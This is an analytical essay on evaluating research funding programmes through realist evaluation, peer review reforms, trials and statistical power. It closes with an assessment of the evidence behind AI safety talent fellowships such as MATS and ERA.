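The studies so far concern what happens after a funder has awarded the money. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, reviewed attempts to improve how funders choose what to fund. The usual method is peer review, in which other researchers assess each proposal, and critics say it is slow, expensive and biased. The team analysed 96 publications and 36 websites. Sixty of the publications gave enough detail for configurations, and the team drew 10 from them, covering 50 changes that funders and others had made.

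They use the realist terms in an unusual way. A context is a part of the process that people often said needed changing, a mechanism is the general change that somebody made to it, and outcomes include people's reactions. Comparing one of their configurations with what a realist explanation would need shows the difference.

| Part | Entry in the review | What a realist would need to know |
|---|---|---|
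| Context | Applying is an unnecessary burden | Which applicants and reviewers, in what kind of competition |
| Mechanism | The funder shortens the application | How people write or judge differently when the form is short |
| Outcome | Applicants take seven days on average to prepare a proposal | Which applicants save time, and whether the funder makes better choices |

This synthesis treats the funders' changes as the mechanisms, rather than people's responses to those changes. Other reviewers had found the same confusion of activity and mechanism in public health. Because of this confusion, a funder can learn from the synthesis what others tried and what followed, but not whether the same change would work with its own reviewers.

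The two theories that guided the synthesis are both too easy to satisfy. The first is that peer review brings bias and burden to some or all of the people involved, and the second is that changes to the process can reduce that bias and burden. One successful change anywhere would make the second theory true.

The review's details are more useful than its framework, because some of them point to how people respond. The NIH cut the research plan in its most popular application from 25 pages to 12. Lawrence Tabak, a senior official there, argued that shorter applications would make researchers and reviewers concentrate on the main idea rather than technicalities. That is a proper mechanism. A plausible rival is that reviewers, with less to read about the plan, might rely more on the applicant's reputation, which would favour people who were already well known.

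The Villum Foundation, a Danish funder, asked for short applications and hid the applicants' names. It then funded more innovative proposals. Since the foundation made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one helped, and a funder that only shortened its forms might not see the same gain.

Responses also explain some side effects. The US National Science Foundation limited the number of proposals that each institution could submit. This reduced its workload, but universities now had to decide whose proposals to send, and researchers complained that the funder had shifted the work to them and increased competition among colleagues. In another scheme, applicants reviewed one another's proposals and could earn a higher score by being honest and reliable reviewers. They were highly motivated, and their reviews were comparable with ordinary ones. But the organisers judged reliability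 partly by agreement with the group. This gives applicants good reason to propose something safe if they expect their rivals to look for consensus, and critics worried that it would discourage unusual ideas.

Recio-Saucedo and colleagues had an advantage over the evaluators of training programmes because some of their sources compared two procedures directly. In one study, panels assessed the same 72 applications in different ways. The standard panel had 12 reviewers, who met in person and read about 100 pages per application. One simplified version used seven reviewers and nine pages, and another used two reviewers who worked alone. Decisions from the simplified versions matched the standard panel's less than 75% of the time, below the level the researchers considered acceptable.

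The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two full panels would agree. If they agreed only 75% of the time, the short version would be nearly as good and far cheaper. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues note that there is no benchmark for a correct funding decision. The evidence on cost is clearer. The National Science Foundation spent $38 million on in-person panels in 2011 and found in a pilot that virtual meetings would save it $5 million a year. Elsewhere, reviewers who met by teleconference gave much the same scores as those who met in person.

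### Whom the evaluators asked

The table below compares the studies on three points that affect how far a funder should trust them.

| Study | People consulted | What the evaluators dropped or came to doubt | People without the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutua and colleagues on DELTAS Africa | Four programme designers | A harmful outcome, after the designers objected | None |
| Mutua on two DELTAS consortia | Researchers, students, collaborators and staff | The assumption that training individuals is enough | None listed |
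| *Understanding global health research collaborations* | Researchers, students, collaborators and staff | Nothing reported | None listed |
| Mutua and colleagues on ARISE students | Eight students and 11 others | Government funding as a context | None |
| Kiisler | Programme designers and participants | The power of grants to bring people home | None listed |
| Cooke and colleagues | Nine health service organisations, for comments on the findings | Nothing | Not applicable |
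| Recio-Saucedo and colleagues | Two funders, informally | Nothing | Unsuccessful applicants, in some of the underlying studies |

The claims about motivation and empowerment are the most affected by who was left out. The evaluation of ARISE students deliberately selected participants who had had a meaningful experience of the programme, which makes sense if the aim is to learn how the programme works when it works. But people who have done well often describe themselves as empowered, and a rejected applicant who found another route to a doctorate might too.

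The frustrated grant writers in the DELTAS consortia had the skills that the programme set out to teach, but the expected results did not follow. This is the clearest case in these evaluations of a mechanism that operated without its outcome. It also did the most to change a theory, since it led Mutua to question the whole strategy of working through individuals.

Several of the evaluators were also close to what they studied. Mutua, lead author of the DELTAS synthesis and the study of ARISE students, had experience of supporting such programmes in Africa. Kiisler had worked in higher education policy for about 20 years and had a professional interest in making Kristjan Jaak more effective. Insiders know which questions to ask, and neither Mutua nor Kiisler produced a flattering account. But insiders are likely to share assumptions with the people they interview, and an outsider might have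 defended the claim about strained teaching for longer.

The range of subjects is also narrow, and even the more specialised studies concern African universities. *Dynamics in implementing the Good Financial Grant Practice* examines, at three universities of different sizes, a tool that funders use to assess how well grant-holding institutions manage money. *Theorising research publication practices among African university-based researchers* covers how researchers decide what to publish and where. A funder in a rich country, whose researchers already have reliable pay and equipment, can't assume that the same contexts will matter there.

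It may already be possible to study what happens when DELTAS Africa funding ends, since one of the programme's designers mentioned that some consortia from the first phase were not funded in the second. If their research hubs and new posts have survived, the programme probably changed the universities. If these have disappeared but the trained researchers are still publishing, it changed mainly the researchers.

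## What it takes to test a claim that depends on context

Most of the evaluators who studied research funding spoke only to people connected with the funded projects. That is rarely enough to test a configuration, which predicts that a programme makes more difference in one context than in another. Suppose the claim is that a stipend brings people into research by making a risky career move affordable. The stipend should then do more for applicants without savings than for those with savings. To check this, an evaluator needs results for applicants with and without savings, and within each group, for those who received the stipend and those who didn't.

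| Share who get a research job (%) | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| With the stipend | 55 | 60 |
| Without the stipend | 25 | 50 |
| Effect (percentage points) | 30 | 10 |

The stipend's effect is 20 points larger for people without savings. If the stipend worked only by showing recipients that the funder believes in them, this difference should be close to zero. As in the invented fellowship with newcomers and committed people, looking at the funded row alone would be misleading, because funded people with savings do slightly better than funded people without.

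An evaluator can write the same table as a regression equation:

Chance of a research job = 50 + 10F − 25L + 20(F × L)

F is 1 for people with the stipend and 0 for everyone else, and L is 1 for people who lack savings. For someone with the stipend and no savings, the equation gives 50 + 10 − 25 + 20 = 55. Statisticians call the last term an interaction. Its value, 20, is how much more the stipend adds for people without savings than for people with savings, which is the difference the configuration describes. The advantage of a regression over a table is that the evaluator can add other facts, such as age or past publications, and see whether the interaction stays close to 20.

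### What realist evaluators collect

Few realist evaluators collect such data. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo (2022), in *Methods in realist evaluation*, searched five databases and analysed 166 published evaluations that reported contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. Of these, 161 (97%) used interviews, and 53 (32%) used only interviews. More than half included some observation, which in this review also covers documents and monitoring data. Only 43 (26%) used a survey. Some surveys measured outcomes, others described the context or recorded beliefs that might point to a mechanism, and a few tried to do all three.

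Interviews are useful because mechanisms depend on people's reasoning, which is hard to measure. But of the interview studies, fewer than one in five used the realist technique, in which participants correct the evaluator's theory. About a third interviewed only the people who ran or delivered the programme, and a fifth interviewed only its users. Evaluators picked interviewees deliberately in 111 studies, but in only six of these did they do so to test part of the theory. To test the claim about savings, they would look for people without savings who had turned down a place, since those people could say whether money was the reason.

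Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo propose that evaluators develop realist surveys, try less common methods such as diaries and participants' own photographs, choose interviewees more carefully, and let theory shape their methods more. The surveys seem the most useful of these to a funder. In a realist survey, the evaluator would treat each respondent as a case, keeping that person's circumstances, reasoning and actions linked. Evaluators could ask fellows about their savings, their plans before the offer and what the money changed. But a survey sent only to fellows would fill only the top row of the table.

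### The dispute over realist trials

The most reliable way to fill both rows is to assign stipends at random among people with savings and, separately, among people without. Chris Bonell, a public health researcher, and colleagues argued in 2012 that evaluators could combine realist methods with randomised trials, and hoped for a "synergistic, rather than oppositional relationship" between the two. Marchal, Westhorp and colleagues, including Pawson, called the idea an oxymoron in *Realist RCTs of complex interventions* (2013). They mainly objected that statistical methods identify regularities, which does not fit the realists' generative view of causes.

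*Realist complex intervention science* (Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues, 2016), which Bonell co-wrote, describes how such a trial works. The evaluators write their configurations before the trial and revise them using interviews while it runs, before they collect the final results. They then use moderation analysis to test whether the effect differs between groups or places, as in the stipend table, and mediation analysis to test possible mediators, such as motivation.

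One of their examples is a Welsh scheme in which doctors refer patients to exercise classes. In the trial, the scheme increased physical activity among patients at risk of heart disease but not among those referred for their mental health. Changes in patients' motivation appeared to explain the gain. The designers had included motivational counselling for this purpose, but staff had not delivered several of the relevant parts well, and interviews suggested that the social side of the classes had motivated people instead. Without the interviews, an evaluator might have credited the counselling, but it would have been hard to show from interviews alone that only one group had gained.

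Fletcher and colleagues also want evaluators to study what the comparison group receives. The Family Nurse Partnership, in which nurses visit vulnerable first-time mothers at home, had strong effects in American trials but no benefits in a large English one. Researchers later suggested that English mothers already had free access to health and social services that many poor American mothers lacked. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs testing. For a fellowship, evaluators would study what applicants do when they don't get a place, which will differ between a city with five rival programmes and a city with none.

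*Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* renewed the objection in 2016. According to Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, the critics accused trialists of confusing mechanisms with activities and with statistical mediation, and argued that trials cannot fully examine how and why mechanisms produce outcomes in particular contexts. Bonell and colleagues replied that realist trials make sense in principle, but accepted that researchers still had to find out whether such trials are feasible and useful.

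Some of the original complaint that a control group strips out context applies more to how evaluators report trials than to the trials themselves. A trial of stipends includes people with and without savings, and that context is lost only when the evaluator publishes a single average. Pawson and Tilley wanted evaluators to compare outcomes across groups defined by context and mechanism, over a series of studies. A moderation analysis makes the same comparison and adds a control group in each context.

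A more serious limit is that the trial randomises the stipend but not the savings. People without savings may also be younger and know fewer researchers, and any of these differences could explain why the stipend helped them more. A regression can adjust only for the differences that were recorded. The funder can run a better test if it can supply the missing condition itself. For example, it could offer a random half of the applicants without savings four months' pay after the fellowship ends, and see whether they accept a place more often than the other half.

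A trial can also compare versions of a programme. A pilot in 12 secondary schools in south Wales compared three ways of getting pupils to teach one another about smoking or drugs, and included a control group. A fellowship that supplies a mentor, money and housing together could be split into versions in the same way, though each would need its own fellows.

Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found realist evaluations inside randomised trials, but still described the usefulness of quantitative methods as a matter of debate among realists. Dyer and Williams, whom they cite, argued in 2021 that realists cannot test their theories without measurement. Ravn had used regression in a realist evaluation, but presented it as a supplement to qualitative evidence. Sample size may matter more to a funder than this philosophical question. Fletcher and colleagues call small samples the major barrier to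 formally testing configurations, and most fellowships are small.

### How many people it takes

Suppose an evaluator compares how many of 60 funded and 60 unfunded people get a research job, and about half of them do. The standard deviation of a yes/no result with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5. The standard error of one group's rate, which measures how much the rate is likely to vary by chance, is 0.5 ÷ √60 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The effect is the difference between the two rates. The squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the effect is √(6.5² + 6.5²) = 9.1 points.

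Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power. That requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. The smallest effect this evaluator can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 9.1, or about 26 points.

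To test the configuration, she has to split each group by context. If half of each group has savings, the four resulting groups contain 30 people each, and the standard error of each rate is 0.5 ÷ √30, or 9.1 points. The effect in one context has a standard error of √(9.1² + 9.1²) = 12.9 points. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of √(12.9² + 12.9²) = 18.3 points.

| Question | People in each group | Standard error (points) | Smallest reliably detectable result (points) |
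|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stipend work on average? | 60 | 9.1 | 26 |
| Does it work for people without savings? | 30 | 12.9 | 36 |
| Does it work better for them than for people with savings? | 30 | 18.3 | 51 |

A difference of 51 points is very large. The stipend would have to raise the chance of a job by, say, 55 points for people without savings and by 4 points for everyone else. The evaluator would detect the 20-point difference in the invented table only about one time in five. When she did, she would overestimate it, because a difference has to reach about 36 points (1.96 × 18.3) to be statistically significant in a sample this size.

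She can use the same reasoning to work out how many people she would need. If N people are split equally among the four groups, the standard error of the difference between the effects is 2 ÷ √N. To detect a difference of 25 points, she needs 2.8 × 2 ÷ √N = 0.25, which makes N about 500, or 125 in each group. Detecting an average effect of 25 points takes only about 125 people altogether. If the difference between contexts is half the size of the average effect, which seems more realistic, detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average.

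These figures are for the most favourable split. If only a fifth of applicants lack savings, a study with 120 people has 12 funded and 12 unfunded people in that context, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 64 points. The evaluator needs fewer people if she can adjust for something she knows about them beforehand. For example, if application scores account for a fifth of the variation in who gets a job, adjusting for them cuts the 500 to about 400. The number also falls when outcome rates are far from 50%, because outcomes then vary less.

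A fellowship with 60 fellows and 60 comparable unfunded people each year would take just over four years to reach 500 people. By then employers might have stopped hiring juniors, in which case the first and last fellows would have entered different job markets. Several fellowships could reach 500 sooner by pooling their records, but only if they asked applicants the same questions.

Evaluators with small samples sometimes compare significance levels instead of effects. Suppose the stipend raises the job rate by 30 points for people without savings and 15 points for people with them, with 30 people in each group. The first effect is 2.3 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.2, so the evaluator may report that the stipend worked only for people without savings. But the two effects differ by 15 points, which is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

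She also risks false positives if she tests many contexts. Among 20 contexts that make no difference, she should expect one to look significant at the 5% level. Fletcher and colleagues report that clinical trials units often reject such analyses because they fear false positives and accusations of "data dredging". Realists can partly answer this objection because they write their configurations down in advance, but only if they also report how many they tested.

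### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In *Incentives and Creativity*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used a larger sample to test one proposed mechanism, that scientists try bolder ideas when their funder forgives early failure. They compared two American funders of biomedical research, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the NIH. HHMI supports selected scientists for long periods, lets them change direction and is lenient at their first review. The NIH mostly funds specific projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure.

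The HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. Since HHMI picks people who are already successful, the economists needed a comparison group of similar quality, and chose 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They asked HHMI's senior administrators what the institute looked for, then recorded signs of those qualities for each scientist, including NIH funding so far and the number of highly cited papers the scientist had published as senior author. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

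Appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator increased a scientist's number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by an estimated 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. They changed topics more, and a wider range of journals cited them. The flops are the most interesting result for a realist because picking better scientists would be expected to produce more hits but not more flops, whereas greater risk-taking should produce more of both.

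According to a critique on the blog Nintil, the comparison group was not good enough to support the 96% increase. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had an unweighted average of 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners. HHMI also interviewed its candidates, so it may have noticed promise that publication records don't show, and the economists' model explained only 16% of the variation in who was chosen. The economists got the 96% from a method they admitted was more prone to bias from earlier trends, while a simpler method gave 43%. They also acknowledged that HHMI's judges might be skilled at spotting scientists who were about to break new ground. Some increase seems likely, but much of it could come from selection.

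Even if the effect is real, it is hard to say which part of the funding caused it, because HHMI's grants were larger and longer than the NIH's and came with fewer restrictions. The comparison is also out of date. *Incentives and Creativity* describes the typical NIH project grant as lasting only three years, but according to Nintil, fewer than 10% ran for three years or less by the time the paper was published. A funder who copied HHMI today would be offering less of an improvement over the usual grant, much as the nurse visits offered less in England.

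Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length. Existing grants are little help because longer ones are usually larger. Among American university grants, each extra year comes with about $500,000 more in total funding. Myers and Tham therefore surveyed professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding, offered each a hypothetical grant of random size and length, and asked how it would change their work.

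In a survey, longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure, a permanent post. The survey covered professors with and without tenure, so it could test whether the effect depends on that context. A professor whose contract is up for renewal next year presumably can't risk a failure, however long her grant is. The effects were small, though. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the chance that professors would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The survey also records what professors think they would do, and they may be wrong.

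Testing the same claim with real grants would cost about $75 million for an experiment with 500 people, half of them funded, because the median grant at these universities is $300,000 over three years. That experiment could detect only a difference of about 25 points or more. If the true effect were two points for tenured professors and zero for everyone else, detecting the difference would take about 78,000 people, by the formula above.

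Professors in Myers and Tham's survey cared much more about money than time. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. If so, a funder that offers smaller but longer grants changes the context as well as the resource, because it will attract different applicants.

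### What interviews can add

Even a small number of interviews is good for finding responses that nobody had thought of, but much worse for estimating how common they are. If one fellow in ten responded to a stipend in some unexpected way, 20 interviews with randomly chosen fellows would have an 88% chance of including at least one who did (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if six of the 20 described a particular response, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

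An evaluator can also use interviews to rule out an explanation for a particular person. If a fellow resigned from her job before she heard about the fellowship, the stipend did not make her resign. To make such facts easier to find, the evaluator could reverse the usual order of a realist interview. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo mention a suggestion that participants first tell their story in their own words, and that the evaluator introduce her theory only afterwards. This reduces the risk that people will simply agree with it.

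Unsuccessful applicants are probably the most neglected source of evidence. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award gives large five-year grants for bold research, and an evaluation that Nintil summarises followed up applicants who did not win. About 80% pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% pursued it in full. Not everything the winners did can therefore be attributed to the award. But reviewers turned down some proposals because they thought another funder would pay for them, so winners might have found it harder than losers to pursue their ideas without the award. The follow-up also can't show whether the losers did the research as well or as quickly as they would have with the money.

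No number of interviews can fill in the bottom row of the stipend table. A fellow can explain what she did and why, but she can only guess what she would have done without the stipend, or with more or less money of her own.

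## Alignment fellowships

Programmes that prepare people for AI safety work have mostly asked participants to make that guess. There seems to be no published realist evaluation of an alignment fellowship. In 2026, a professional evaluator who was new to the field and had no stake in it audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. They included research fellowships such as MATS, courses such as BlueDot Impact's, and AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and seems to be the oldest of them.

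| What the programme had published | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

Some of the headline figures are hard to interpret. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months", but it does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, claims in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but the evaluator found the figure nowhere else. Talos, a governance fellowship, gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations.

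The evaluator found that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it, including the least favourable estimate. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that he believed AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. If so, MATS has had more scrutiny than the table suggests, but other funders can't use unpublished investigations, and outsiders can't tell whether they included a comparison group.

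### Near-miss applicants as a comparison group

The evaluator proposed a regression discontinuity study that could start from records the programmes already keep. Most programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just below the cutoff are probably about as able as those just above it, so if those just above it do much better afterwards, the fellowship is the likely reason.

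The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. An evaluator can find this information on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without a survey. The programmes would need fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification for using their data. The evaluator also recommended publishing the outcome definitions in advance and having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who had been a fellow.

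The design depends on scores being noisy near the cutoff, and there is some evidence that they are. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. His average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". In MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of the fellowship's selection process, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of three cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. However, mentors rated only the people who got in, and a test can look useless among people who all did fairly well on it.

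The design would be harder to apply at MATS than the audit suggests, because MATS has no single cutoff. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the weakest and scored the rest, about 600 went forward, and mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the 600, but mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of that group. Nearly everyone on both sides of the cutoff would have ended up without a place, so the comparison could not measure the fellowship's effect.

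A better comparison would be between people on the waiting list and the lowest-ranked people who received offers from the same mentors. But by the previous section's calculation, even comparing all 120 with all 63 could reliably detect only effects of about 22 percentage points or more. The evaluator who did the audit expected this problem and recommended pooling applicants across programmes.

Some rejected applicants reapply, and others join a different fellowship. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. They made up about a quarter of the pool but 86 of the 188 people whom at least one mentor ranked. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 139 had done more than one. A near-miss group would therefore include future fellows of the same programme and of other programmes. Comparing fellows with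 this group would show how much they gain from a place this year over reapplying or going elsewhere. That would help a funder decide whether to pay for a larger cohort, but it would be little help in predicting what would happen if nobody ran fellowships.

### Faster careers, scarce mentors and a few exceptional fellows

Kidd objected that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that the programme does not expect to be the reason each of them was hired. He cited an earlier MATS survey in which 10% of alumni said the fellowship had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Asya Bergal, who funds such programmes at Coefficient Giving, quotes a grantmaker who says he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

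This good point affects when an evaluator should measure outcomes. Suppose fellows take eight months on average to find a research job and equally able near-misses take 20. The fellowship would then add about a year of work per fellow. For a cohort of 60, that is about 60 years of research, as much as adding six people who each stay for ten years. But the fellowship would seem to have added many researchers after one year, and might seem to have added none after three. The evaluator replied to Kidd that time to a first job is easy to observe, so a near-miss comparison could measure acceleration too.

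In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened at all, but this includes people who were only unsure. The response rate was 46%, so if none of the other alumni would have agreed, the share of all alumni would be about 36%.

One commenter, who compared the field unfavourably with global health, suggested choosing one MATS cohort at random from the best applicants. Kidd opposed this. He described mentors as the programme's main client. They volunteer their time, want to work only with the strongest applicants and are harder to find than good fellows. He also thought the field has only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so a weaker cohort would be a serious loss. The evaluator pointed out that the near-miss study is retrospective, so it would not assign any mentor a fellow she had not chosen.

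If the shortage really is of mentors, a fuller evaluation would also have to cover how they would otherwise spend their time. A mentor who gives a fellow three hours a week might have spent them supervising a new colleague, in which case the fellowship moved some supervision from one beginner to another. None of the 17 programmes seems to have published anything on this.

A contributor from ML4Good, which runs training programmes in AI safety, said that his organisation runs a course of 15 people mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so it does not measure the effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar worry, the evaluator replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the fellowship may make the most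 difference to people near the cutoff.

Nobody has the data to settle this. It depends partly on whether selectors can recognise the best people in advance. The contributor could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who turned out to be among the best, which suggests they can. The senior researcher's second ratings and the weak link between MATS applications and mentors' ratings suggest they can't do so reliably. If selectors often miss the best people, a large enough study of near-misses would include some of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. He was already doing safety research on a grant when he joined MATS, so he would probably have entered the field anyway, but the fellowship may have changed what he did there. This is his own account, but it is a reason not to assume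 that committed people gain nothing from a fellowship.

Another commenter thought the audit undervalued selection, because a programme that picks good people saves employers the trouble of finding them. The evaluator agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The first sift of applications may not cost much. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one post, which would take about 6 hours to read at 30 seconds each or 56 hours at five minutes each. Interviews, work tests and bad hires probably cost much more, so the saving depends on whether employers shorten those later stages for fellows.

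### What MATS alumni credit

The best published evidence on mechanisms is the MATS alumni survey of late 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports how many times respondents named each way the fellowship had helped them: skill (32), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from the mentor (21), one-to-one support from staff (13) and other reasons (6).

The analysis is unsigned, but it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it, because the set it belongs to, which covers selection, uses application records only MATS would hold and recommends changes for the autumn 2026 cohort.

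The written summary does not match the table. According to the summary, connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and alumni named skill less often, but skill has the highest count in the table. The summary makes sense only if the CV, connections and references are combined, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. That comparison depends on the survey's categories, since splitting skill into coding, writing and choosing projects might have produced a different total.

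The figures on employers are less reliable. The table shows 100% of the 11 respondents from one cohort at an AI safety organisation and 91% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). In another cohort, the shares are 94% and 100%. The two shares add up to more than 100% in each cohort, so respondents may have ticked several kinds of employer, or the analyst may have misread the answers. The summary gives a lower range of 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations. A funder should ignore these figures until MATS explains them.

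The survey was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to be among its 123 respondents. Alumni who returned to their old jobs had less reason to reply and less change to attribute to any mechanism. The list of mechanisms has no category for money, so the survey can't show whether the stipend mattered, unless some of the six people who gave other reasons meant the stipend.

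### The assumptions ERA wrote down

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, published its theory of change in 2023, when it was an eight-week paid programme on risks that could destroy humanity, including those from AI. It listed the assumptions behind its activities and how confident it was in each.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for the fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applicants |
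| Fellows are keen to learn | High | At least 81% named learning among their top priorities |
| Meeting researchers leads to collaboration | High | Past fellows valued networking most; academic studies |
| Doing a project helps fellows judge whether the career suits them | Medium | Past fellows valued "testing fit"; studies in related fields |
| Established researchers will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers ERA attracted |
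| Fellows stay in the field afterwards | Low | Personal contact and web searches, which suggested about 80% |

ERA has written down its assumptions and evidence in much more detail than most funded programmes do, and an evaluator could start from them. But the evidence does not always support the assumption it is cited for. Six hundred applicants are evidence that people want to be fellows, but not that employers want to hire them. Past fellows who enjoyed networking may never have collaborated with anyone they met. ERA was least confident that its fellows would stay, which is the assumption the programme most depends on.

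An impact consultant who reviewed ERA's theory of change ranked it in the top tenth of the more than 20 she had worked on. She told ERA to think about mechanisms, because a fellowship does not automatically lead to its intended outcomes, and suggested asking which features of the location, timing, content or mentor matching made those outcomes more likely. That would help, but these are all features of what ERA offers. A realist would also ask how fellows or mentors think and act in response, such as whether meeting a senior researcher makes a fellow confident enough to send him a draft.

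ERA counted a fellowship as a success if the fellow went into research on these risks, but also if she found that another career suited her better. It asked whether it could tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". ERA could do so by asking fellows before the programme how likely they were to stay in the field and how sure they were of that answer. If the programme helps fellows test their fit, they should finish surer of their plans than they started, whichever way they decide, and those who leave should not come back a year later.

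### Skill, credentials, connections and paid time

The survey and ERA's assumptions suggest at least four ways a fellowship could help someone get a research job. They differ in who would benefit and why.

| | Context | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | She is able but has never had close supervision, and employers check what applicants can do | She learns to choose and finish a project, and her work improves |
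| Credential | Employers can't easily judge her, but trust the programme or her mentor | They take her place or her mentor's reference as evidence and interview her |
| Connections | She knows nobody in the field, and employers often hire people they have met | People she has met tell her about posts and think of her when one comes up |
| Paid time | She can't afford months without pay | She gives up other work and does research full time |

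If the fellowship works by teaching skills, fellows' work should be rated higher than that of applicants who narrowly missed a place, even when the markers don't know who was a fellow. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the programme. A funder could also pay some of the narrowly rejected applicants to submit a project of the same size, and have the panel mark both sets with names removed.

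MATS has mentors' ratings of its fellows, but these would not work as a substitute. A single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the several dimensions that mentors score, which suggests that a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates her higher on everything. Data on returning applicants are more promising. MATS has application data on many of them from at least two dates, so an evaluator could estimate how much people improve without the fellowship. That estimate would be too high if only those who had improved applied again, and the evaluator would have to account for any change in scoring between cohorts.

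If fellowships help people get jobs mainly as a credential, fellows should get more interviews as soon as they can list the fellowship on their CVs, before they have had time to learn anything from it. The effect should also shrink as more people hold the credential, whereas a skill stays mostly as useful however many people have it. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people who would finish AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. Programmes know when their fellows started and, from alumni records, roughly when they found jobs, so to test the first prediction they would only need to ask fellows when they got their first interviews.

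A mentor's reference works like a credential, but only with employers who trust the mentor. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described a reference from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate as better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some asked for a standard evaluation from each mentor that covered research judgement, speed, communication and independence. If a programme provided these evaluations for a random half of its fellows and that half got more interviews, this would be good evidence that employers were responding to mentors' judgements, because the two halves would be equally skilled on average.

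Connections differ from references, because someone can tell a fellow about a vacancy without vouching for her. If connections matter, fellows should often end up at organisations where they met people during the programme, and those who took part remotely should gain less. Programmes know where each fellow worked, who her mentor was and where she went next, but they may not know whom she had met before she applied. One researcher in Bergal's collection of career stories joined a reading group at Harvard, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on to work there. An evaluator using alumni records would credit the fellowship with the connection, though he had made it before he applied. Evaluators could check for this if programmes asked applicants which organisations' staff they already knew.

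MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the strongest type of reference for getting a place. Newcomers should benefit most from the connections a fellowship provides, but existing connections help applicants get in, so the people with the most to gain may be the least likely to be selected.

The stipend has the least evidence behind it. In the earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, though the money may still have let them work longer hours. The survey did not include people who turned down a place because they could not afford it, but programmes presumably know who declined an offer and sometimes why. MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 cohort reported that funding and publication record were still the two biggest obstacles fellows faced afterwards, so money may matter more after the fellowship than during it. If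 fellowships work mainly by paying for time, people given the same money without a mentor, office or famous name should do about as well.

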